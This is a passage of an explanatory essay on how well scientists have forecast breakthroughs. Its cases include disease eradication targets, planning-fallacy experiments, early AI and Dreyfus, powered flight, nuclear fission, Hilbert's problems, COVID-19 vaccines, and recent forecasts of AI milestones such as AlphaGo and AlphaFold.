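Later target dates were for more modest goals or particular tools. In 1984 the US Agency for International Development announced that a malaria vaccine should be ready for worldwide use within five years. WHO first recommended one for wide use in 2021, which gives a slippage ratio of about 7.4. In 1998 WHO and its partners set a target of halving malaria deaths by 2010. The death rate nearly halved between 2000 and 2015, so by that measure the target was only about five years late.

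Progress against malaria is far behind the current targets. In 2015, WHO called for case and death rates to fall by at least 75% by 2025 and 90% by 2030. According to WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025), the case rate rose from 59 per 1,000 people at risk in 2015 to 64 in 2024, when it needed to be 18 to stay on track. The death rate fell only from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000, when it needed to be 4.5. There were about 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, and 95% of the deaths were in WHO's African region, mostly among children under five. If current trends continue, WHO expects nearly 67 cases per 1,000 in 2030, more than eleven times the target.

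Underfunding is part of the explanation, as it was for fusion. Countries and donors spent $3.9 billion on malaria in 2024, compared with the $9.3 billion a year that WHO thought necessary by 2025. The Global Fund, a major donor, has since cut its allocations to countries for 2026–2028 by an average of 18%, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa*.

The evolution of resistance is still a problem too. Forty-eight of the 53 countries that reported on resistance to pyrethroids, the most common insecticides on bed nets, had confirmed it. Four African countries have confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin, the basis of the best current treatments, though the drug combinations still cure most infections. But newer nets work better against resistant mosquitoes, and WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) says 25 countries are introducing malaria vaccines.

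### Why smallpox was easier

The World Health Assembly first called for smallpox eradication in 1959, but provided little money. In 1966 it approved an intensified programme, which began in January 1967 with a ten-year target. Even then, many experts doubted it would succeed, including WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau. The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia called Ali Maow Maalin, developed a rash on 26 October 1977. The programme had taken about 10.8 years, a slippage ratio of 1.08. Counting from 1959 gives 18 years, but the earlier effort had no comparable budget or target date.

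Edward Jenner had solved the main scientific problem long before 1967 by introducing a smallpox vaccine in 1796. By the 1960s manufacturers could freeze-dry the vaccine so that it survived tropical heat, and one dose gave years of protection. Unlike Clinton's target date, WHO's was therefore for delivering a vaccine rather than inventing one.

Smallpox also had unusual biological weaknesses. It infected only people, so it couldn't return from animals. Nearly everyone who caught it had an obvious rash, and people usually spread it only once they were ill. Survivors were immune and didn't carry the virus for life. The virus changed too little to escape the vaccine.

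These features made it possible to stop outbreaks without vaccinating everyone. If each patient infects five others in a population with no immunity, mass vaccination has to protect about 80% of people to bring that number down to one. Because patients were easy to find, health workers could instead isolate them and vaccinate their contacts. The vaccine often worked even a few days after exposure. A similar search would miss most people with HIV, who can feel well for years, and many people with malaria, who carry parasites without symptoms.

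### Polio and Guinea worm

A programme can have suitable tools and still miss its target date. In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000, and in the late 1990s Satcher, then the US Assistant Secretary for Health, still gave the end of 2000 as the goal. The programme's partners have since moved the date several times, and now aim to certify the world free of wild poliovirus by the end of 2027. The slippage ratio is already over 3. Effective vaccines existed from the start, but only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. Fighting and mistrust have also kept vaccinators away from some children in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and the weakened virus in the oral vaccine occasionally regains its ability to cause paralysis.

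Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, has no vaccine or effective drug, but filtering the water prevents it. The World Health Assembly set a target of eradicating it by 1995, and health agencies later moved the date to 2009, 2015, 2020 and then 2030. The delay was partly due to infections in dogs, which researchers in Chad unexpectedly discovered in 2012.

The polio and Guinea worm programmes have still prevented nearly all cases of the diseases they set out to eradicate. Annual polio cases fell from an estimated 350,000 in 1988 to 99 cases of wild polio in 2024, and annual Guinea worm cases fell from about 3.5 million in 1986 to 15 in 2024. Eradication requires zero cases, so a programme can prevent more than 99.9% of cases and still miss its target date by decades.

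## Why scientists might underestimate difficulty

Most forecasts that gave a date for machine translation, early AI or fusion power were too early. People who think scientists generally underestimate difficulty have suggested several causes. Scientists may ignore how long similar work took, read too much into a first success, overlook problems they haven't met yet, or benefit from announcing a near date. The first of these causes has the best experimental support, but most of that evidence comes from students predicting when they would finish their own assignments.

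### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report that became their 1979 paper on the planning fallacy, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, which is about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the plot is singular information and the sales of other novels are distributional information. They argued that planners rely mainly on singular information even when they have both.

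Predicting from a plan tends to produce early dates because a project finishes on time only if nothing important goes wrong. If twenty independent problems, such as a strike, a late delivery or a bad storm, could each delay a building, and each has only a 5% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding a margin for delays rarely helped enough, because people start from their original date and adjust it too little.

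Kahneman and Tversky, who named the planning fallacy, ran no experiment on it, but they cited a study in which engineers underestimated how long power station repairs would take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it on Canadian university students in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In their best-known study, they telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses and asked when they expected to submit them. The other studies covered smaller tasks.

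| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Actual ÷ predicted | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 29.7% |
| School projects due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37.1% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 42.5% |
| School projects, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43.6% |
| A computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29.3% |

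The thesis averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true ratio of actual to predicted time is higher. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by then. Although the predictions were too early on average, students who predicted longer times tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

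Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students were optimistic just to look good. They told some of those predicting school and personal tasks that the researchers would compare their predictions with what happened, and these students were just as optimistic as the others. The students also seem to have believed their predictions, since on average they were 74% sure of finishing their school projects on time, twice the share who did. However, a reader's comment on *Planning Fallacy*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Wikipedia's summary of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias.

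The evidence that students were late because they ignored the past is weaker. When they thought aloud, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the project, 7% were about past experiences and 3% were about possible problems. But students who finished on time were not significantly more likely to mention the past.

In a further experiment, the researchers asked some students to describe how the assignment could take as long as their work usually did, drawing on problems they had met before. This cut their average underestimate from 1.3 days to 0.1. But the typical size of their errors did not fall, because their predictions were now too late about as often as too early. Simply recalling past assignments made little difference.

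*Backward planning*, a paper on whether people predict better when they plan a task backward from its end, reports that later researchers have found the same underestimation in many personal, academic and work tasks. The explanation is more controversial. In 2005 Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued that people do use their memories of past tasks, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were.

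### From a thesis to an open problem

These results may not apply to a whole field. The students knew how to write a thesis, whereas nobody knew how to build a fusion power plant in 1955. Much of the students' delay probably came from other commitments or procrastination. Most of their smaller tasks also had deadlines, which they usually met, but a scientific problem can stay open indefinitely.

A scientist who forecasts when a field will succeed is mostly predicting other people's work. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when someone else would finish the computer assignment. They guessed 8.5 days on average, but the actual figure was 6.8, so they were too pessimistic, unlike students predicting their own work. This suggests that a scientist might be too optimistic about her own laboratory and too pessimistic about everyone else's.

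Working in a team does not seem to prevent optimism. *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two studies in which Buehler and colleagues followed hundreds of business students and found that groups were even more unrealistic than individuals.

Kahneman and Tversky called the date of an effective cure for leukaemia "essentially unique", because forecasters had little or no information about similar cases. Someone who forecasts the first solution to such a problem can hardly be blamed for neglecting past cases, but may still underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible delays will happen. The experiments are therefore a good reason to distrust a project leader's date for his own project, such as Dostert's for machine translation, but they don't justify multiplying every scientist's forecast by 1.6.

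### Judging the distance from the first step

A first success can mislead people who aren't planning any of the work themselves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that AI work on game playing, problem solving and translation had all gone through an early success, a burst of optimism and then unexpected difficulty. He wrote that, by the researchers' definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. Dreyfus later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to Bar-Hillel.

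One of Dreyfus's examples was Herbert Gelernter, whose program had proved simple geometry theorems. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. By 1965 Dreyfus considered this forecast "totally discredited".

Chess shows how an early success could mislead. If each player has about 30 legal moves, a program that looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to consider 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. Looking eight moves ahead takes 30⁸, or about 656 billion. The four-move program does about a millionth of the work, though it may seem halfway to looking eight moves ahead. Dreyfus thought good players avoided most of this search by noticing which part of the board was worth examining, and that nobody could reduce this ability to explicit rules.

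Even sceptics could be too optimistic. Dreyfus noted that in 1957 Edwin Reifler expected that in about two years a machine would be able to read a whole printed page. In 1959 Bar-Hillel, a sceptic who collected failed predictions like this one, wrote that the best estimates he knew of put a reliable and versatile print reader five years away. Ray Kurzweil's company unveiled a machine that could read ordinary print in many typefaces in 1976. The wait was about 9 times as long as Reifler had expected and 3.4 times as long as the estimates Bar-Hillel repeated.

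Dreyfus was right that a first success is weak evidence of how much work remains, but that means the remaining work could be small as well as large. He also chose fields that had stalled, so his examples can't show how often early successes lead quickly to a solution.

Dreyfus's own forecasts were poor because he treated a few years of slow progress as evidence of a limit. He classed natural language translation as "totally intractable" for digital computers and expected them to have only limited success at chess and Go. Yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by searching about 200 million positions a second, a kind of enumeration that Dreyfus thought would never be enough. Neural networks, which learn from examples, later succeeded at Go and translation. Their success partly supports his doubts about explicit rules, but they run on digital computers, and he had said that success would require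 an entirely different kind of machine.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In the 1980s, Russell Andersson built a robot at Bell Labs that played the game.

### Steps that nobody has seen

Even a careful forecaster can only count the steps she knows about. Suppose she sees four steps that must be done in order and will take five years each, so she forecasts 20 years. If the sequence also includes three five-year steps that nobody has noticed, the work will take 35 years, a slippage ratio of 1.75. When all steps are equally long and must be done in order, the ratio is (seen steps + unseen steps) ÷ seen steps.

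But the same seven steps could also take less time than she forecast:

| What happens | Steps in the longest sequence | Years | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the four steps she saw, one after another | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Three unseen steps, all seven one after another | 7 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Seven steps, divided among three teams working at once | 3 | 15 | 0.75 |
| A new method removes five of the seven steps | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |

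Dividing the work helps only if the steps don't depend on each other's results, and a new method could add steps. Both approaches could still realistically help. A modern neural network learns all the stages of vision together, so nobody has to perfect each one separately, as early vision researchers tried to do.

Steps that scientists don't foresee make their forecasts too early only if those steps tend to add more time than unforeseen shortcuts save. There is some reason to expect this in fields where researchers discover one problem only by solving another. For example, researchers could not study how a very hot plasma leaks out of a magnetic field until they had made such a plasma.

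A forecast can also be too early even when scientists know every step, if they add up the most likely time for each one. Suppose a problem has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of taking five years and a 20% chance of taking fifteen. The most likely time for each step is five years, but the average is seven, so the expected total is 28 years rather than 20.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether estimating the parts of a task separately makes predictions more accurate. When people predicted how long an office task would take as a whole, the average predictions of two groups were 13% and 26% too low. When they estimated the parts separately, their totals were 0% and 8% too low. In a study of software development, however, adding up the parts gave higher but less accurate estimates. Listing the parts works best for familiar jobs, where people can name most of them.

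### Incentives for near dates

Scientists seeking money, like companies, may also announce earlier dates than they actually expect. The best test would compare what scientists tell funders with what they would bet in private, but nobody seems to have published one.

In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), the research group AI Impacts guessed that voluntary public statements about human-level AI were less than a decade more optimistic than survey answers. That guess excludes the separate effect of optimists choosing to enter the field. Even if the gap is real, it need not come from incentives, because journalists and publishers may prefer to print forecasts with short timelines.

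The evidence from construction is stronger, though it concerns costs rather than dates. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. Forecasts had not improved in seventy years. The researchers argued that honest mistakes would have become smaller with experience, so promoters were probably misleading people to win approval. This inference is reasonable, but honest planners who ignored past projects could have produced much the same pattern.

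Incentives can also push predicted dates later. A contractor who pays a penalty for lateness has reason to add extra time to an estimate, and a scientist whose field has been ridiculed for missed dates may prefer to give a distant date or none at all. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people often underestimate how long work will take even when the mistake hurts them, which suggests that changing the incentives would not remove all of the error.

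### Do forecasters expect breakthroughs before they die?

People may also predict that a breakthrough will come just in time for them to benefit from it. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old forecasting on the same day would tend to name dates about thirty years apart.

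Kaj Sotala tested this on predictions about human-level AI that he and others had collected. He assumed that most forecasters would live to 80 and kept only each person's earliest prediction. Of 46 forecasters, 19 expected AI within their lifetimes and 27 expected it later. This is a weak test, because a 30-year-old could name any date in the next fifty years without thinking about death. A better test is whether the dates cluster around the forecasters' expected deaths. In a version of the analysis with 37 predictions, only six were within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and most were decades away.

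The sample is small and the assumption about life expectancy is crude, but a strong effect should still have been visible. AI Impacts also concluded that the law probably doesn't affect AI predictions much. Some people may well hope to see a breakthrough before they die, but this doesn't explain why so many forecasts have been too early.

### Where the errors should be largest

If these explanations are right, forecasts should be worst for problems with many dependent steps and little feedback. Errors grow with the number of steps when they all tend in the same direction, or when people keep discovering steps that nobody had counted. Independent errors that are as likely to be too high as too low partly cancel, so across sixteen equal steps, the typical percentage error in the total would be only a quarter of that for a single step.

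Having done a task many times should help people forecast how long it will take, because they know the steps and how long each one took, but only if they use that knowledge. The students mostly didn't, and they underestimated everyday tasks by a slightly larger factor than they did their theses. The power station engineers were also too optimistic about a routine job.

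## Problems solved sooner than leading scientists expected

Leading scientists have sometimes expected a problem to take decades, or called it insoluble, a few years before someone solved it. The best-known examples are powered flight and nuclear energy, and the most recent is COVID-19 vaccines. However, most of the older statements are second-hand or contain no date. The forecasts for COVID-19 vaccines are the best documented, and they were wrong by much less than the famous ones.

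### Clarke's two failures

Clarke, who proposed the law about elderly scientists, explained such mistakes in "Hazards of Prophecy", two chapters of his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. The book began in 1961 as a series of essays for Playboy, according to a foreword by Clarke quoted in Arsov's *Quotes* (2025).

In what Arthur C. Clarke called a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve was the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who claimed to have shown that flight was impossible. Clarke says earlier writers had already published all the basic facts of aeronautics, in a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017). His examples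 of a failure of imagination included the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear power before anyone had discovered fission.

A careful critic could have caught a failure of nerve at the time, but the only protection against a failure of imagination is to leave room for surprises. However, the two are much easier to tell apart afterwards. Clarke already knew which of the claims published before 1903 were true, while the Wright brothers had to test them.

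### Flight

Newcomb made his case in the Independent on 22 October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights flew, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an article about the disbelief that greeted them. One of his arguments was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes its wing area four times as large but its weight eight times as great, so each square metre of wing has to support twice the weight. The arithmetic is right, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. An engineer can also give it proportionally bigger wings or a lighter frame.

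Newcomb gave no date, but a New York Times editorial had given a rough one two weeks earlier, after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with none ten thousand. At that rate, he reckoned, mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working machine in one to ten million years. IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* puts the editorial 69 days before the first flight. The writer was a journalist mocking Langley, and he probably didn't mean the number seriously. He does seem to have believed that a working machine was a long way off, since Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts that the paper advised Langley on 10 December to stop wasting his time and money.

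Wilbur Wright's forecast is more interesting because he was working on the problem himself. In a speech in Paris in November 1908, he said that in the summer of 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew about 2.3 years later, on 17 December 1903, which gives a slippage ratio of about 0.05. The longest flight that day lasted only 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* dates the first practical aeroplane, which could turn and stay up for half an hour, to October 1905. By that stricter test, the ratio is still only 0.08.

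Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark about when men would fly seems to survive only in later accounts, which give different figures. In testimony for a patent suit, Wilbur recalled saying that men would not fly within the brothers' lifetimes. Fred Kelly, who wrote a biography of the Wrights with Orville's help, gave the figure as a thousand years. The two accounts have in common only that Wilbur was very discouraged.

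Wilbur Wright had good reason to be pessimistic in August 1901. The brothers' glider that year produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables, and it was hard to control. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested some 200 wing shapes and made their own tables. The glider they built from the new figures in 1902 flew well, and they made it steerable by adding a movable rudder. In August 1901, then, Wilbur was only months away from having a method for designing wings. His case doesn't fit either of Clarke's categories well, since some of the facts he relied on were wrong. It is also an exception to the planning fallacy, because he was far too pessimistic about his own project.

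### Nuclear energy

Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, made his famous "moonshine" remark about atomic energy at a British Association meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, but reporters recorded it differently. The Times of the next day, as quoted by Today in Science History, reported him as saying that anyone who expected power from the transformation of "these atoms" was "talking moonshine". Nature (1933) gave only a paraphrase, in which such expectations were "the merest moonshine". But Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version in which he was speaking only of "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge". In a biography published in 1939, he is reported as adding that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

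The differences matter because the qualified version was true and the last version was a bad forecast. At least one report was badly garbled. According to the cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), Rutherford said scientists had split the atom into at least eighty constituents, probably a confused reference to the eighty-odd chemical elements.

Rutherford was right about the method he was discussing. At his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried 700,000 electron volts, the machine put in about four million times as much energy as the reactions released. Backreaction (2011) compares this with trying to fuel an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the European physics laboratory,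 and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in The Times and thought of a way around the problem while crossing a London street. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates this to 12 September, although Szilard himself was unsure of the month. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could start two more, and nobody would have to keep firing particles at it. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

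Szilard had a mechanism for a chain reaction but no element that would work. He first suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong, and later indium. Nuclear Secrecy calls the details of his chain-reaction patent "kind of a confused mess". He had assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and in the last days of 1938, having ruled out indium, he wrote to ask the Admiralty to withdraw it. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two. A month after sending his letter, Szilard cabled London to disregard it.

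Other scientists' opinions had been mixed. Badash and colleagues cite the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky, who wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected this to happen after travel to the moon, but it happened 27 years before. Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons would be enough to achieve this. But in 1936 Niels Bohr said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal seemed. Even the optimists didn't predict that a heavy nucleus would break into two large pieces.

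Physicists were still too pessimistic after the discovery of fission. Frisch at first thought that the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction, presumably because the deposits would not have lasted. Rutherford had similarly argued years earlier that if large-scale atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago "on this ancient planet". In 1972 French scientists found that it had happened, when uranium at Oklo in Gabon sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.

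*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said 10%. Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942, less than four years after Hahn and Strassmann's fission result. A single success doesn't show that 10% was a bad estimate, and Fermi at least gave a number.

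Many nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built an atomic bomb, it would be the next generation, according to Badash and colleagues. The first bomb took six years and about $2 billion. Bohr said in April 1939 that a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". He was roughly right about the effort, but he offered it as a reason why nobody would build one. Physicists didn't know about fission until December 1938, and afterwards they failed to foresee how much money and labour a government would provide in wartime.

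### Hilbert's three problems

Around 1920 the German mathematician David Hilbert gave a lecture on number theory in which he is supposed to have ranked three unsolved problems. He hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Perhaps the youngest people in the room would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. But nobody present would live to see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. (By contrast, √2 is not transcendental, because it solves x² = 2.)

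The story comes from Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was there as a student, and most people know it from Constance Reid's 1970 biography of Hilbert. Siegel later worked on the third problem himself, so he had reason to remember the remark, but also to enjoy telling it.

Mathematicians solved the problems in the opposite order. In 1929 Alexander Gelfond introduced a method that worked for similar numbers, and in 1930 Rodion Kuzmin extended it to 2^√2. The method is to assume that the number is not transcendental and build a function that equals zero at many points. Its values at certain other points must then be extremely small. But the assumption also implies that any nonzero values there would have to be larger, so they must be zero. Repeating the argument gives the function more zeros than it can have, so the assumption is false.

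Andrew Wiles completed a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, using a connection with elliptic curves that nobody suspected in 1920. A twenty-year-old in Hilbert's audience that year would have been 94 when Wiles finished. The Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

If Hilbert's "nobody present" implies at least sixty years, the ratio of actual to predicted time for 2^√2 is below 0.17. If he expected to live another 25 years, the ratio for the Riemann hypothesis is already above 4. So in one lecture he badly overestimated how long one problem would take and badly underestimated another. He was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because of recent progress, including G. H. Hardy's proof in 1914 that infinitely many of the relevant points lie where Riemann conjectured they all do. For all three problems he lacked the necessary method, which for the Riemann hypothesis still hasn't been found,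 and he couldn't tell from the problem how far away that method was. His lecture is better evidence that scientists err in both directions than that they are generally pessimistic.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Forecasts of COVID-19 vaccines are easier to check because people made them in public, with dates. On 11 February 2020 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general of WHO, said the first vaccine could be ready in 18 months. In early March Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, said a usable vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Paul Offit, who had helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, thought even that was "ridiculously optimistic". The usual benchmark was the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, which had taken about four years.

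Formal forecasts were cautious too. In late April 2020, superforecasters (people the company Good Judgment had selected for their past accuracy) thought the United States was unlikely to distribute enough Covid-19 vaccine doses for 25 million people by the end of March 2021. It did so around the beginning of February. In June 2020, Patrick Kane, Jonathan Kimmelman and colleagues at McGill University surveyed 28 vaccine experts, whose typical best guess was that a vaccine would be available to the general public in September or October 2021.

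Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States followed on 11 December. Russia had approved a vaccine in August, before any large trial. Tedros had forecast 18 months, and it took just under ten, a ratio of 0.54. Fauci's range was also too long if measured to the first authorisation. But he was talking about a vaccine ready for use, and if that means when every American adult became eligible, on 19 April 2021, it took 13.5 months and his forecast was right. By the same measure, the experts in the McGill survey predicted a date about five months too late.

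Some people were more optimistic. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer says he wrote in June 2020 that two types of vaccine would probably prove highly effective and be in large-scale use by late 2020. But he chose this example to show that he was a good forecaster, and he admits that some of his other predictions did worse.

The vaccine's developers had a long head start. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003, and they knew that a vaccine should train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and antibodies are more useful against the earlier shape. By 2017 researchers had shown that changing two amino acids in the spike of the related MERS virus held it in that earlier shape. Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna both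 used the same change in their vaccines.

Their vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike. Scientists first got cells in living mice to make proteins this way in 1990, but the RNA was fragile and tended to cause inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to the RNA greatly reduced the inflammation, and other researchers developed fatty particles to protect it and carry it into cells. A company then mainly had to change the instructions to target a new virus. Moderna settled on its sequence two days after Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an injection on 16 March.

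Testing took most of the remaining time, and the developers shortened it by overlapping stages that companies normally run one after another. Both large trials began on 27 July. The virus was spreading so fast that there were soon enough cases to show how well the vaccines worked. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 8 people who got the vaccine fell ill, compared with 162 in a placebo group of similar size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162).

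Governments also paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If a factory costs $500 million and a vaccine has a one in five chance of succeeding, building the factory early wastes $400 million on average. That is too risky for most companies but worthwhile for a government facing a pandemic. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion.

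In February, forecasters could not have known how much money governments would spend. By June they knew about most of the money and the overlapping trials, but still didn't know whether an mRNA vaccine would work, since no regulator had ever approved one. Vaccine developers were also lucky that most people's immune systems can clear this virus, but not HIV.

### "Never" and other dates

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio | What the forecaster lacked |
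|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: human flight | 50 years | 2.3 years | 0.05 | A method for designing wings |
| New York Times, 1903: human flight | 1–10 million years | 69 days | almost 0 | Knowledge of the Wrights' work |
| Rutherford, 1933: nuclear power | No date | 9 years to a reactor | none | The discovery of fission |
| Hilbert, about 1920: 2^√2 | Over 60 years | 10 years | below 0.17 | Gelfond's method |
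| Tedros, 2020: first COVID-19 vaccine | 18 months | 9.7 months | 0.54 | Knowledge of the funding and trial results |
| McGill survey, 2020: vaccine for the public | About 15 months | About 10 months | about 0.65 | Trial results |

The most extreme ratios come from statements that someone recalled years later or that a journalist made in jest. The dated forecasts that experts published have ratios above 0.5.

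Claims that something is impossible are poor evidence of how accurately scientists predict dates. Events can disprove a prediction of "never" but can't confirm it, because the thing might still happen later. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines. Nobody has built one in the 250 years since, yet people who collect failed predictions don't count this as a success. If they count only claims that events have settled, every "never" on their list will be wrong, however good scientists are at recognising impossible things. Rutherford's qualified statement was about what physicists could do with the knowledge they had in 1933, so it isn't really a forecast.

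Another objection is that these problems were not solved quickly. The Wrights drew on a century of work by others, the first mRNA vaccine came thirty years after the experiments in mice, and the smallpox vaccine was 170 years old when WHO began its ten-year campaign. Tedros's forecast was still wrong, because it was about how much longer a vaccine would take from February 2020. But his error is limited evidence about problems at an earlier stage. A scientist who had predicted in 1990 that an mRNA vaccine would reach the public in ten years would have underestimated the time by a factor of three.

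## Forecasts of AI progress since 2015

Specialists have made far more scored forecasts about AI since 2015 than about any older problem. The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s were nearly all too early, but most of the recent forecasts of AI test scores were too late, sometimes by a factor of five. Over the same years, many people gave dates that were too early for self-driving cars and the replacement of radiologists.

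### Go and protein structure

In May 2014 Wired asked Rémi Coulom, the author of one of the best programs for the board game Go, when a machine would beat a top professional without a head start. He guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. In a book published that year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also estimated about a decade by extrapolating the programs' recent improvement of roughly one rank a year. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. That was 22 months after Coulom's guess, a slippage ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) of 0.18.

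A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, sequences. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick out promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. If the first network narrows each choice to five moves, only 5⁴, or 625, sequences remain. Researchers first showed that neural networks could predict experts' moves well in late 2014, a few months after Coulom spoke.

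Progress in predicting protein structure also surprised specialists. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, teams in a contest called CASP use amino acid sequences to predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. The organisers score predictions from 0 to 100 and treat about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. In the hardest category, the best teams had long scored around 40. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018, and in November 2020 AlphaFold 2 achieved median scores of 87 in that category and 92.4 overall.

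Most of the evidence about what experts expected comes from statements made after the advance. Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said that it had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. The structural biologist Janet Thornton said she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. These recollections are probably honest, but they aren't forecasts recorded in advance. Anyone who extrapolated from the 2018 contest would have been much less surprised.

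AlphaFold 2 also left much unsolved. It predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into that shape. It was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, and its designers did not build it to predict how several proteins fit together or how a single mutation changes a shape. Later versions are much better at predicting the structure of combinations of proteins.

### The 2016 survey

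Surveys are better evidence than Go and protein structure, which people remember partly because the results were surprising. In a survey, researchers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, 21% of those they contacted. For each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, a random subset of at least 24 respondents estimated when AI would reach it.

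A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders can usually see only what laboratories have done, so they probably score some feasible milestones as missed.

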